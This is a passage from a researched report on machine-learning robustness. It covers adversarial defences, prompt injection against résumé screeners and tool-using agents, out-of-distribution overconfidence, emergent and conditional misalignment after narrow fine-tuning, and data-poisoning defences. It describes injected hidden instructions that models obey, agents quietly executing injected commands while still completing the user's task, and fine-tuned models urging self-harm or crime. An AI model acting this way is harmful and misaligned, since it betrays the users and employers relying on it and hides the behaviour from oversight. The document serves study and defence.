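The guarantee covers only the stability of the answer. If the model wrongly classifies a failing pump as healthy, smoothing may prove that the wrong answer is stable.

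### Formal verification

Formal verification tries to prove, without random sampling, that no permitted change can alter the answer. One approach calculates the range of values each part of the network could take. If every feature of the linear model can move by 0.04, the failing pump's score stays between 0.1 and 0.9, which proves that the alarm will sound. If every feature can move by 0.1, the range is −0.5 to 1.5, and the proof correctly fails because some changes of that size would stop the alarm from sounding.

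In a deep network, simple ranges become too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, range arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so the method may fail to prove that a safe input is safe. Exact methods avoid these errors by checking cases separately. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off, and 50 units that could go either way give up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a thousand trillion. Search methods can rule out most of these combinations, but sometimes too many remain to check.

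Vassilev and colleagues describe progress from Reluplex, which verified small networks exactly, to later systems that handle larger ones. They still name the computation required, scale and the restricted range of supported operations as the main limits. These limits should matter less for a small model that takes 20 sensor readings than for an image classifier, so narrow industrial models are probably among the better candidates for verification. The builder still has to specify which input changes to allow, and the proof covers only those changes.

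### Why so many defences failed

Researchers have proposed many defences that need fewer resources, but others have broken a large share of them. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 defences. In most cases, the designers had tested their defence against existing attacks, while the later researchers used adaptive attacks, which they designed with knowledge of the defence.

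The failures often came from defences that hid the gradient without removing the weakness. Suppose the builder of the linear model rounds every feature to the nearest 0.1 before scoring it. A tiny change to a feature now usually leaves the score the same, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack fails because it has no direction to follow. But a change of 0.1 still moves each rounded feature by one full step, so the original attack lowers the score by 1.0, as before. The attacker can find it by calculating the gradient as if the rounding were not there.

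Adversarial training, smoothing and verification have withstood attacks better. Adversarial training uses a strong attack during training, so the model has already been trained on something close to the worst case. Smoothing and verification rest on proofs, so an attacker can defeat them only by violating the proofs' assumptions.

### Prompt injection

Language models have a related weakness that attackers can exploit without any mathematics. In prompt injection, an attacker adds instructions to the material a model is supposed to process, and the model follows them. For example, a model that screens résumés receives the employer's instructions and the applicant's words as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream forces it to treat the applicant's words only as data.

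In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on 150 pairs of job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles by adding text that a human reader would not see. They counted an attack as successful if a model then gave the candidate a higher rating. With GPT-4o mini, a false notice that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements succeeded 97.5% of the time, while a hidden list of relevant keywords succeeded only 6.6% of the time. Reasoning before answering seemed to help, since attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded about 95% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and about 20% at a high one.

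Screening résumés is subjective, and the three people who rated a sample of the pairs often disagreed. But on the 19 pairs that all three considered unsuitable, the models rejected 94.7% of candidates without an attack and 57.6% with one. Although the sample is small, the drop is hard to explain as a difference of opinion.

Newer models remain vulnerable. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for language models that use files and software tools, judged 19.6% of attacked runs to be compromised on average. GPT-5 often carried out the injected instruction as well as the user's task, which it finished in 94.3% of attacked runs. A user who checked only whether the task was finished would usually have seen nothing wrong.

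### Does fine-tuning help or hurt?

Evidence is mixed on whether training can stop crafted inputs from misleading a model, largely because the studies started from different models. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (Suri and McCrae, 2025) started with models that had never had instruction training, the stage that teaches a model to do what a prompt asks. This follows an earlier method named JATMO, based on the idea that a model trained on only one task has not learned to follow other instructions. Suri and McCrae fine-tuned three such models on 1,500 examples of summarised product reviews. Prompt injections succeeded between 10% and 25% of the time on average, compared with 100% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an instruction-trained model that they fine-tuned on the same examples.

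The protected models also wrote summaries that matched the reference texts far less closely. That comparison is unfair to them, because GPT-3.5 had written the references. Among the three, though, the model with the best summaries was also the easiest to hijack. The experiment used old models and only 72 prompts for each of two kinds of attack, so it supports the idea but doesn't give a rate a builder could rely on.

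Most builders start from an instruction-trained model, and custom training can make such a model easier to attack. In *AQUA-LLM*, Gungor, Sood and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six small models on multiple-choice questions about computer security. Accuracy rose from about 70% to between 97% and 99%. But the average attack success rate also rose, from 52% to 76% after training on one set of questions and to 84% after training on the other, which had only 116 examples. The attacks were attempts to get harmful answers about cybercrime, so the result is more about weakened safety training than about inputs that divert a model from its task.

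In a similar experiment, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025), in *CyberLLMInstruct*, saw Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection fall from 0.95 to 0.15. Their training data deliberately included malicious examples, such as phishing and malware, so an ordinary company should not expect such a steep drop. But harmless examples can also weaken safety behaviour, and *DataRx* (2026) found this even in training for a specific task. That paper suggests that earlier studies missed the effect because they used models with stronger safety training and low learning rates. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) plausibly attributes the effect to fine-tuning rewarding a model for complying with the task but not for staying safe.

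Together, these studies suggest that narrow fine-tuning does not remove a model's tendency to follow instructions, and can weaken the earlier training that limited it. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. For example, if a model sorts technicians' notes and the system accepts only a fault category as output, an injection can cause a wrong category but cannot leak a password.

### Training a model to ignore injected text

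Fine-tuning can also target prompt injection, in a similar way to adversarial training. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, inserted unrelated instructions into the data part of ordinary training examples and trained models to prefer the answer to the real task over the answer to the inserted instruction. With Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, the attack success rate fell from 95.7% to 0.5% on one benchmark and from 14.7% to 1.9% on a tool-use benchmark. Across eight measures of ordinary usefulness, the largest loss was 2.7 points.

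When the inserted text always came at the end of the data, the model learned the shortcut of ignoring the last instruction, even if the user had written it. It then completed only 15.5% of the tool-using tasks, compared with 84.5% when the text's position varied across the training examples.

Those low attack rates come mostly from fixed sets of attacks, and attackers who adapt to the defence have done much better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences for language models, including Meta-SecAlign, and found none robust. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the designers had reported rates near zero. Two defences that rely on careful prompt wording let through as little as 1% of a standard set of attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones.

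Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power. Few job applicants have that, so a defence that stops only familiar tricks could still be worth having against them. But the researchers also ran a public contest in which more than 500 participants found hundreds of successful injections by hand. Although programs are better than people at finding attacks on image classifiers, patient people with no special equipment can find attacks that work on language models, and they can share them.

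Defensive training also hurts honest users. Mu and colleagues trained a model to point out foreign instructions in its data, and average attack success fell from 42.2% to 26.8%. Adding a warning to the prompt brought it down to 16.0%. But the share of honest candidates the model accepted fell from 46.2% to 35.9% with training alone, and to 26.8% with both measures. An employer using both would reject about two in five of the honest candidates it would otherwise have accepted. Some of the apparent protection may also come from the model accepting fewer candidates overall.

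Ignoring suspicious text can also be a mistake. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that in translation, extraction or editing, the text may be part of the material. It therefore trains a model to prefer processing the text as data over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. For example, a technician's note might read "ignore the alarm on pump 4 until the new seal arrives". A model that obeys the note could hide a failing pump, and one that skips it would miss that the seal is worn.

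## What does a model do with inputs unlike its training data?

Many unexpected inputs arise without an attacker. When a plant buys a new compressor or a sensor works loose, the model receives readings unlike any its builder collected. An ordinary classifier has no mechanism for rejecting such an input, so it does the same arithmetic and returns an answer in the usual format. The likely size of the error depends on what has changed.

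### Four kinds of change

Sometimes only the mix of familiar cases changes. Suppose the maintenance model catches 90% of failing machines and raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy ones. At a plant with 1,000 machines, 100 of them failing, it raises 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so two alarms in three are right. If better upkeep cuts the number of failing machines to 10, the model, at the same rates, raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are right.

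A model has more trouble with a new kind of case. The plant may connect a compressor to a model whose records cover only pumps, or a pump may develop an electrical fault when the model has labels only for bearing faults. The model still has to choose one of its existing labels. The result can be little better than guessing, as it was for Zou and colleagues' fault model on one set of unfamiliar bearings.

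The relation between input and outcome can also change. After a switch to a better lubricant, a vibration pattern that used to precede failure by less than a week might not lead to failure for months. A successful model can also change this relation, because once technicians repair every machine that sets off an alarm, failures no longer follow the readings that used to precede them. A model retrained on those records could learn that the readings are harmless, unless the technicians also record what they found. Checking the inputs will not reveal these changes because the readings look the same, so the operator has to compare predictions with later outcomes.

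A faulty sensor gives readings that no longer describe the machine, even though the machine hasn't changed. A dead sensor that reports zero makes the machine look perfectly still. If a replacement sensor reports in inches per second instead of millimetres per second, a failing pump that vibrates at 12.7 millimetres per second appears in the data as 0.5, and the model may well classify it as healthy. Retraining on such readings would be a mistake, though retraining is often the right response to a new machine or lubricant.

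### Why a classifier can be confidently wrong

A builder might hope that the model's confidence would fall on strange inputs and so give a warning. It often doesn't, partly because of how a classifier calculates confidence. The network gives each class a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For two classes, A and B,

confidence in A = e^(score A) / (e^(score A) + e^(score B))

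With scores of 2 and 0, this gives 7.39/8.39, or 88%. Multiplying both scores by ten, to 20 and 0, raises the result to more than 99.9999%.

The probabilities of the classes the model knows must add up to one, so the model can't assign any to "none of these". The probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so scores of −98 and −100 also give 88%, even if scores that low would mean the input resembled neither class.

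A network's overconfidence can get worse as inputs move further from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For almost any input, as every number in it is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100%.

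The proof relies on such a network being piecewise linear. Each unit is either on or off, and as long as none switches, every class score is a linear function of the input. The switching points divide the input space into a finite number of regions. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. An input that moves outwards along a straight line therefore eventually reaches a last region and stays there. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the highest score and the next one keeps growing. In the two-class case, a gap of 2 gives 88% confidence, a gap of 4 gives 98%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. The theorem excludes networks that give two classes identical weights within a region, but normal training is very unlikely to produce one.

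A change of units can multiply inputs in this way. If a plant's vibration sensors switch from inches per second to millimetres per second, every reading grows by a factor of 25.4. Hein and colleagues measured how far they had to scale up random noise before four image classifiers reached 99.9% confidence, and the median factor ranged from 1.5 to 28.1 across the classifiers. These figures don't transfer directly to vibration readings, which aren't random pixels, but they suggest that a unit error could scale inputs enough to make a model overconfident.

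The theorem does not apply to inputs limited to a fixed range, because α can no longer grow forever. In practice, however, this limit did not prevent overconfidence. When the researchers forced the scaled noise back into the range of valid pixel values, the ordinary classifiers were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

They also trained a network to give low-confidence predictions on noise images. Half of each training batch consisted of noise images altered to make the network as confident as possible, and the loss pushed the network to assign equal probability to every class for these images. The table gives the average confidence of a network trained to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

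| Images shown to the network | Ordinary training | Training with noise added |
|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, from other classes | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |

With ten classes, the network is least certain when it gives each one a probability of 10%. The added training did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 and worked very well on noise, but it did not help with photographs of unfamiliar objects. Those photographs are closer than noise to what a narrow model receives in practice. For example, a new compressor probably produces plausible vibration signals rather than static.

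Other designs behave better far from the data. In a radial basis function network, each score is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples, and Hein and colleagues proved that such a network gives every class nearly the same probability when an input is far away. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to an ordinary network and proves that this class becomes the most probable as an input moves away from the data. Both results apply to inputs very far from the data, so they guarantee little about an input that is only somewhat unusual. Builders can also have the system calculate a separate score for how unusual an input is and abstain when the score is high.

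### Shortcuts

Shortcut learning can also make a model fail on inputs that look ordinary to a person. The model has learned to rely on a feature, such as the electrical hum of a failure-prone machine, that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere.

Suppose a builder pools 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals. The first hospital treats very ill patients, and 300 of its X-rays show pneumonia, compared with only 10 at the second. Each hospital prints its own mark in the corner of its X-rays. Suppose a model uses only this mark and scores every X-ray from the first hospital above every one from the second. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one with ties counting as half, would be a moderately good 0.78 on the pooled data. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Within either hospital, the model's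 AUC would be exactly 0.5, because every X-ray there has the same mark.

The ordinary test set does not expose the model's reliance on hospital marks, because its X-rays come from the same two hospitals and have the same marks. The model's confidence does not expose it either, since an X-ray from a third hospital may be normal in every respect except the marks. To find a shortcut like this, a builder has to test within each source separately or on data from a source the model has never seen.

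### Medical models in new hospitals

Medicine has some of the best evidence on how models perform when moved between sites, because hospitals record what happened to their patients. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to study how well networks trained at some hospitals screened patients at others, and found that performance varied.

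A model can perform worse on new data even when the data come from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a network that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on test patients from the first dataset, collected between February 2020 and February 2021, and 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution, which ran until January 2022. The two periods overlap, so the passage of time may be only part of the cause.

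The best-known case of a deployed model is one that warns hospital staff which patients are at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells patient-record software, built it. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version had fixed coefficients, so it gave the same signs the same weight wherever it ran. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that in outside tests, this version's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

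In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which trains on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2026, tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Local training is a likely reason for this large improvement, but it is hard to be sure because Epic also replaced a simple regression model with a more flexible one, and the studies differ in how they define sepsis and whether they score whole stays or single predictions.

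The new version still varied a lot between institutions and raised many false alerts. A model can do this even with a good AUC, because AUC measures only how well it ranks patients. When the condition becomes rarer, AUC stays the same but a smaller share of alerts are correct, as happened at the plant with only 10 failing machines. The study recommends that each hospital check the model on its own patients. The same advice applies to a plant that buys a maintenance model trained elsewhere.

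### When narrow fine-tuning changes unrelated answers

A language model accepts almost any text, so it can receive inputs that have nothing to do with its fine-tuning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that some answers told users to electrocute themselves or called for the eradication of humanity. The training data contained nothing of the kind. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the subject of the fine-tuning.

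How often the effect appeared depended on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the often-quoted rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected for their interesting answers. On 48 questions that the same team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, so the security flaws caused it, rather than training on code in general.

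Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one field can make it misbehave in others, just as fine-tuning on bad code can. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and correct answers caused none.

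An organisation could create such a dataset by accident, for example by training an assistant for technicians on old repair advice that nobody has checked. But when Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, they detected misalignment only once bad examples made up about 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code. A typical repair archive probably contains a smaller share of bad advice than that.

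### How far the effect depends on the model and the test

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models and found a consistent effect in only two. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. The two consistent cases were very large models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. Across all the models, including GPT-4o, larger ones tended to change more (a correlation of 0.67). Training on reckless medical advice had a much stronger effect and affected all 12 models.

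Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and found no clear relation to size. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on questions outside the subject of the training data. For each kind, they expressed the increase as a share of the largest increase possible:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60% is therefore a shift of 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, a model half its size. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because none of these eight models had more than 70 billion parameters, while the link with size that Schreiber and Goldstein found came mainly from models above 200 billion.

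The results at both extremes may have other explanations. Ministral lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ordinary ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left part of most of its layers untouched, which may be why it changed so little. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

Misalignment is also hard to measure, because another language model usually judges the answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on odd but harmless material. The rate was 5.9% after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 4.5% after training on toilet humour. A rate of a few per cent may therefore reflect unusual training data in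 general, so studies without a harmless comparison set are hard to interpret.

A low rate can also be misleading. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on insecure code. On average, the models had a rate of 0.00 on the eight standard questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on the study's own scale.

### Competing explanations

Many researchers explain emergent misalignment in terms of personas. A model learns from its pretraining text to imitate many kinds of character, including villains and people who give bad advice as a joke. When it is fine-tuned on bad answers, strengthening a character who would give all of them lowers the loss with a smaller change to the model than learning each answer separately. The model then also takes on the rest of that character's behaviour.

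Wang and colleagues tested this by breaking GPT-4o's internal activity into about two million features and looking for those that fine-tuning had strengthened. One was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model's activity produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed such answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) did the same in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and the researchers traced the features to web text about villains and domination.

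*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona pattern before any narrow fine-tuning. This addresses the objection that a feature found by comparing a model before and after it went wrong may only reflect the damage.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue instead that the effect is ordinary generalisation, strongest near the training data. They ran 822 prompts through each original model and measured how closely its internal activity on each prompt resembled the average for the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave the most harmful answers to the prompts closest to that average. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent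 Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal response to a prompt before fine-tuning predicts how well it behaves on that prompt afterwards.

The −0.73 probably overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise, and reported the result from the best-performing layer of each network.

Their other experiments are harder to explain with a simple persona account. Presenting the same material as code instead of advice roughly halved the misalignment rate, although a model with a villainous persona should be equally misaligned in both cases. They also extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. If both models had acquired the same persona, this should have reduced the second model's misalignment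 rate, but the rate rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.

They also compared fine-tuned models with models that had only been told to be evil, and found no overall link with distance in the models given the instruction (the average correlation was −0.08). This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. In one of the four models, the instruction produced the same pattern as fine-tuning.

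The two accounts are partly compatible, because fine-tuning could strengthen several persona features, each most active on prompts that resemble the training data that strengthened it. The evidence counts mainly against the idea that a single evil persona takes over on all prompts.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that in the seven training runs where insecure code caused misalignment, the models had learned on average 93% of the task before the misalignment appeared. In five of the seven, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of task performance. They conclude that the misalignment comes from training past the point where the task is learned. This did not hold for medical advice, where harmful answers appeared early and no stopping point avoided them at that level of performance. The timing therefore seems to depend on how close the training subject is to the test questions,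 which fits the distance account.

### Misalignment that appears only in familiar contexts

Further training can give a model a low misalignment score on standard questions, but the problem may remain on other inputs. Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on insecure code and gave it 35 small updates on secure code, after which its misalignment score on the standard questions was 0.1%.

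Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. But when the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as Python text, as in the training data, 22.3% of answers were misaligned with a mixture containing 20% insecure code. Models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations also passed the standard questions but failed the ones with coding cues.

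Another of their datasets contained recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisoned. When the poisoned recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

These models have in effect learned a backdoor that nobody planted, and its trigger is the subject or format of the bad examples. The ordinary examples helped create it because the model learned from them which inputs call for good behavior, much as clean data strengthened a deliberate backdoor in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

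Most prompts to a narrow model resemble one small part of its training data, while such prompts are rare for a general chatbot. If a plant fine-tunes an assistant on a mixture of bad repair advice and ordinary conversation, the technicians' everyday questions will be the most likely to draw harmful answers, and testing with a standard set of general questions could miss the problem entirely.

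## Can poisoned data be found or made harmless before it shapes the model?

False records can come from attackers or careless technicians, and a builder can try to keep both kinds from shaping the model. The builder can restrict who can change the data, search it for suspicious records, or train the model so that a few bad records have little influence. Each approach stops some poisoning, but an attacker who knows which filter to expect can often get past it.

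### Controlling who can change the data

Provenance is a verifiable record of where data came from and who changed it. In the maintenance log, it would link each entry to a sensor or technician, a time and any later corrections. The record doesn't prevent false entries, but if a contractor turns out to be dishonest, the builder can remove everything that contractor wrote and retrain. Versioning, or keeping a fixed copy of the data used to train each model, lets the builder identify which models learned from those entries.

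A digital signature reveals whether data has changed since it was signed. The supplier computes a hash of the file and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. If an intruder changes even one reading after that, the check fails. But the signature proves only that someone with the private key signed this exact data, not that the data is accurate. A contractor who records failing pumps as healthy can sign the false entries with a valid key, and they will pass the signature check.

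Separating duties makes that fraud harder. If the technician who writes a repair record can't also approve it for training, a false record gets through only if the approver is complicit or doesn't look closely. At a plant where only two or three people read the log, a hurried approver is probably the greater risk.

The operator can quarantine data that users supply by holding new submissions in a separate store, checking them, and limiting how many any one account can add to the next training run. The delay makes a flood of similar submissions easier to notice. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe an earlier method that uses each record's arrival time, under the assumption that an attack occupies only short stretches of a long history. That assumption fits a burst of false spam reports, but not slow tampering such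 as a contractor falsifying two entries a month.

### Schema and range checks

A schema lists the fields each record must have, with their types, units and permitted values. A program can reject a record that has text in the temperature field or a speed the machine cannot reach. These checks take little effort and catch accidental errors as well as crude poisoning.

They also limit how much damage one record can do. In the earlier regression example, nine clean points lay at (1, 1), and one poisoned point at (10, −10) changed the slope from 1 to about −0.83. Suppose the system clips x and y to the range −2 to 2, replacing any value outside the range with the nearest limit. The poisoned point becomes (2, −2), and the slope is

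w = (9 − 4) / (9 + 4) = 5/13, or about 0.38

The slope is now positive, but for an input of 1 the model predicts 0.38 instead of 1. If an attacker adds two more such points, the slope becomes negative again, at about −0.14. Rejecting the out-of-range record would restore a slope of 1, but an attacker who knew the limits would submit (2, −2) instead.

The same can happen with real data. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* tested poisoned data on models that predict warfarin doses, keeping the poisoned values within the valid range of doses. The poisoned data amounted to 2%, slightly more than the 1.7% that each of the dataset's 59 contributors supplied on average. Across seven types of model, the median error rose by about 30%, and the number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one fell by about a fifth.

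One of the seven, Huber regression, was almost unaffected. It gives large errors less weight than squared loss does. But a method that resists one attack may do harm under another. When Jagielski and colleagues tested Huber regression against their own attack on house-price data, its error was more than three times that of a model with no defence.

### Checking labels and testing single records

In a label audit, a second person relabels a sample of the records without seeing the original labels. Random sampling works poorly when the poison is rare. In the hypothetical log of 20,000 records with 20 relabelled gearbox failures, checking 500 random records gives about a 40% chance of finding at least one of them. Checking 3,000 raises the chance to 96%. Comparing the log with invoices for gearbox parts could find all 20 with much less work, provided the attacker doesn't also control the invoices.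 Clean-label poison would pass either check, because its labels are correct.

Another approach tests how each record affects the model. Nelson and colleagues, who attacked the SpamBayes filter, also proposed a defence called Reject on Negative Impact. The builder trains a small model with and without a given record and rejects the record if it lowers accuracy too much. According to Jagielski and colleagues, the defence has some success with spam, where one email containing every word in the dictionary does noticeable harm, but it doesn't suit tasks where each record has little effect. In some of their regression tests, the model's error was larger with the defence than without it. The defence should also miss most backdoors, because they barely affect accuracy on clean data.

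Some defences compare new records with a trusted set that people have already checked. Koh and colleagues note that a builder with plenty of trusted data could train on that alone. They consider it an open question whether a defence with only a small trusted set can stop attackers without also rejecting unusual but legitimate records.

### Trimmed loss

A builder can also use a training procedure that leaves out the records that fit worst. Jagielski and colleagues' method, TRIM, first fits a model to a random subset of the data. It then measures the error on every record and refits the model to the records with the smallest errors, repeating these steps until the result stops changing. The builder has to set the number of records to keep.

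TRIM recovers the correct slope in the clipped example from any starting subset. If it starts with eight clean points and the poisoned one at (2, −2), the first fit has a slope of 4/12, or 0.33. The squared error is 0.44 at each clean point and 7.1 at the poisoned one, so TRIM drops the poisoned point, and the next fit has a slope of 1.

Without clipping, TRIM usually fails. A line fitted to eight clean points and the poisoned one at (10, −10) has a slope of −0.85. The squared error is 3.4 at each clean point but only 2.2 at the poisoned one, because that point has pulled the line towards itself, so TRIM keeps the poisoned point and leaves out a clean one. It finds the right line only if the first random subset excludes the poisoned point, which has a one in ten chance of happening. Running TRIM from many random starts and keeping the fit with the lowest loss would solve the problem here.

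Jagielski and colleagues prove a limit on the error of a model trained on the best possible subset of the data, though TRIM may not find that subset. Suppose an attacker adds α × n poisoned points to n clean ones. For ordinary linear regression, the model's mean squared error on some (1 − α) × n of the clean points is then at most 1/(1 − α) times what training on clean data alone would give, or 1.25 times when α is 20%. In most of their experiments, TRIM kept the increase in error below 1%. One attack on an undefended model multiplied the error on house prices by 60.

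The guarantee lets the model fit up to 20% of the clean records badly, and rare failures could be among them. TRIM also depends on the builder's guess of how much poison there is. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* tested different guesses on data that was 4% poison. Guesses that were too low left poison in, and guesses that were too high removed useful data. The paper's proposed version of TRIM, which searches for the best guess, outperformed the original across 26 datasets.

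### Clustering and spectral signatures

A neural network has to represent a backdoor's trigger in its internal features in order to respond to it. Activation clustering takes the training examples that share a label, groups them by these features and looks for a group that doesn't belong. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) turned the same idea into a score for each example.

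The builder first trains a network on the suspect data. For all examples with a given label, the method takes the features R(xᵢ), their average R̄, and the direction v along which the features vary most. The spectral score is

score of example i = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

The builder removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network from scratch.

Suppose a class has 95 clean examples scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and 5 poisoned examples around 12 on the first axis. The average on that axis is 0.6, and v points along it because the poisoned examples stretch the data in that direction. A typical clean example, near 0 on that axis, scores about 0.4. A clean example at 3 scores about 6, and a poisoned one scores about 130.

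Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates nearly all the poison if the squared distance between the centres of the clean and poisoned groups is at least 6σ²/p. The poisoned share of the class is p, and σ² is a ceiling on the variance of either group in any direction. For the guarantee to apply, the centres must be about 11 standard deviations apart at 5% poison and about 24 at 1%.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 marked and mislabelled images to a class of 5,000. Before filtering, the networks classified between 74% and nearly 100% of marked test images as the attacker wanted. After filtering and retraining, the rate was within 1.5 percentage points of that of a network trained on clean data. In the hardest case, the filter missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, but the retrained network classified only 2.0% of marked images as the attacker wanted,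 compared with 1.2% for the clean network. A filter may therefore not need to catch every poisoned image. The method also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into one class, which made the clean images more varied.

The method failed on raw pixels, so a builder has to train a network on the poisoned data before training a clean one. The method also requires an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and it removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a class of 200 machine failures and a limit of 20, it would discard 30 records, all of them genuine if nobody had attacked.

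Poison without an obvious mark or a wrong label is harder to find. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the researchers specified which class contained the poison and had the filter flag about 135 images from a set of 800, of which 100 were poisoned. In most tests the filter found none of the poisoned images, and in the best case almost half. It missed them because their features were too similar to those of the clean images.

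### The limits of outlier removal

Koh and colleagues tested five automatic filters, each of which removed the most unusual 5% of every class. Two measured a record's distance from the centre of its class, one of them only along the line between the two class centres. The other three measured how far a record was from its nearest neighbours, how badly a trained model fitted it, and how much it departed from the main patterns in the data. These filters defeated every older attack the researchers tried.

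Attacks designed to evade the filters succeeded. With only 3% poisoned data, they raised the error of a linear spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and the error on film reviews from 12% to 29%.

The filters failed because they treated suspicious records as independent mistakes. Poisoned records that resemble one another are each other's nearest neighbours, so none of them looks isolated. A small amount of poison hardly moves the centre of a class, so an attacker can predict how far from it a record can lie without being filtered out. Poisoned records can also fit the model well, because training pulls the model towards them, as the point at (10, −10) pulled the line. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large parameters to limit the effect of any one record, often made the damage worse because the model could no longer fit both the clean and the poisoned records.

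These attackers had the large advantage of knowing the clean training data, the test set and the builder's training procedure. When the builder used a different loss function or a single quick pass through the data, filtering out badly fitted records greatly reduced the damage. The attacks also only had to fool programs, and Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the poisoned records might look strange to an expert.

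### Partition voting

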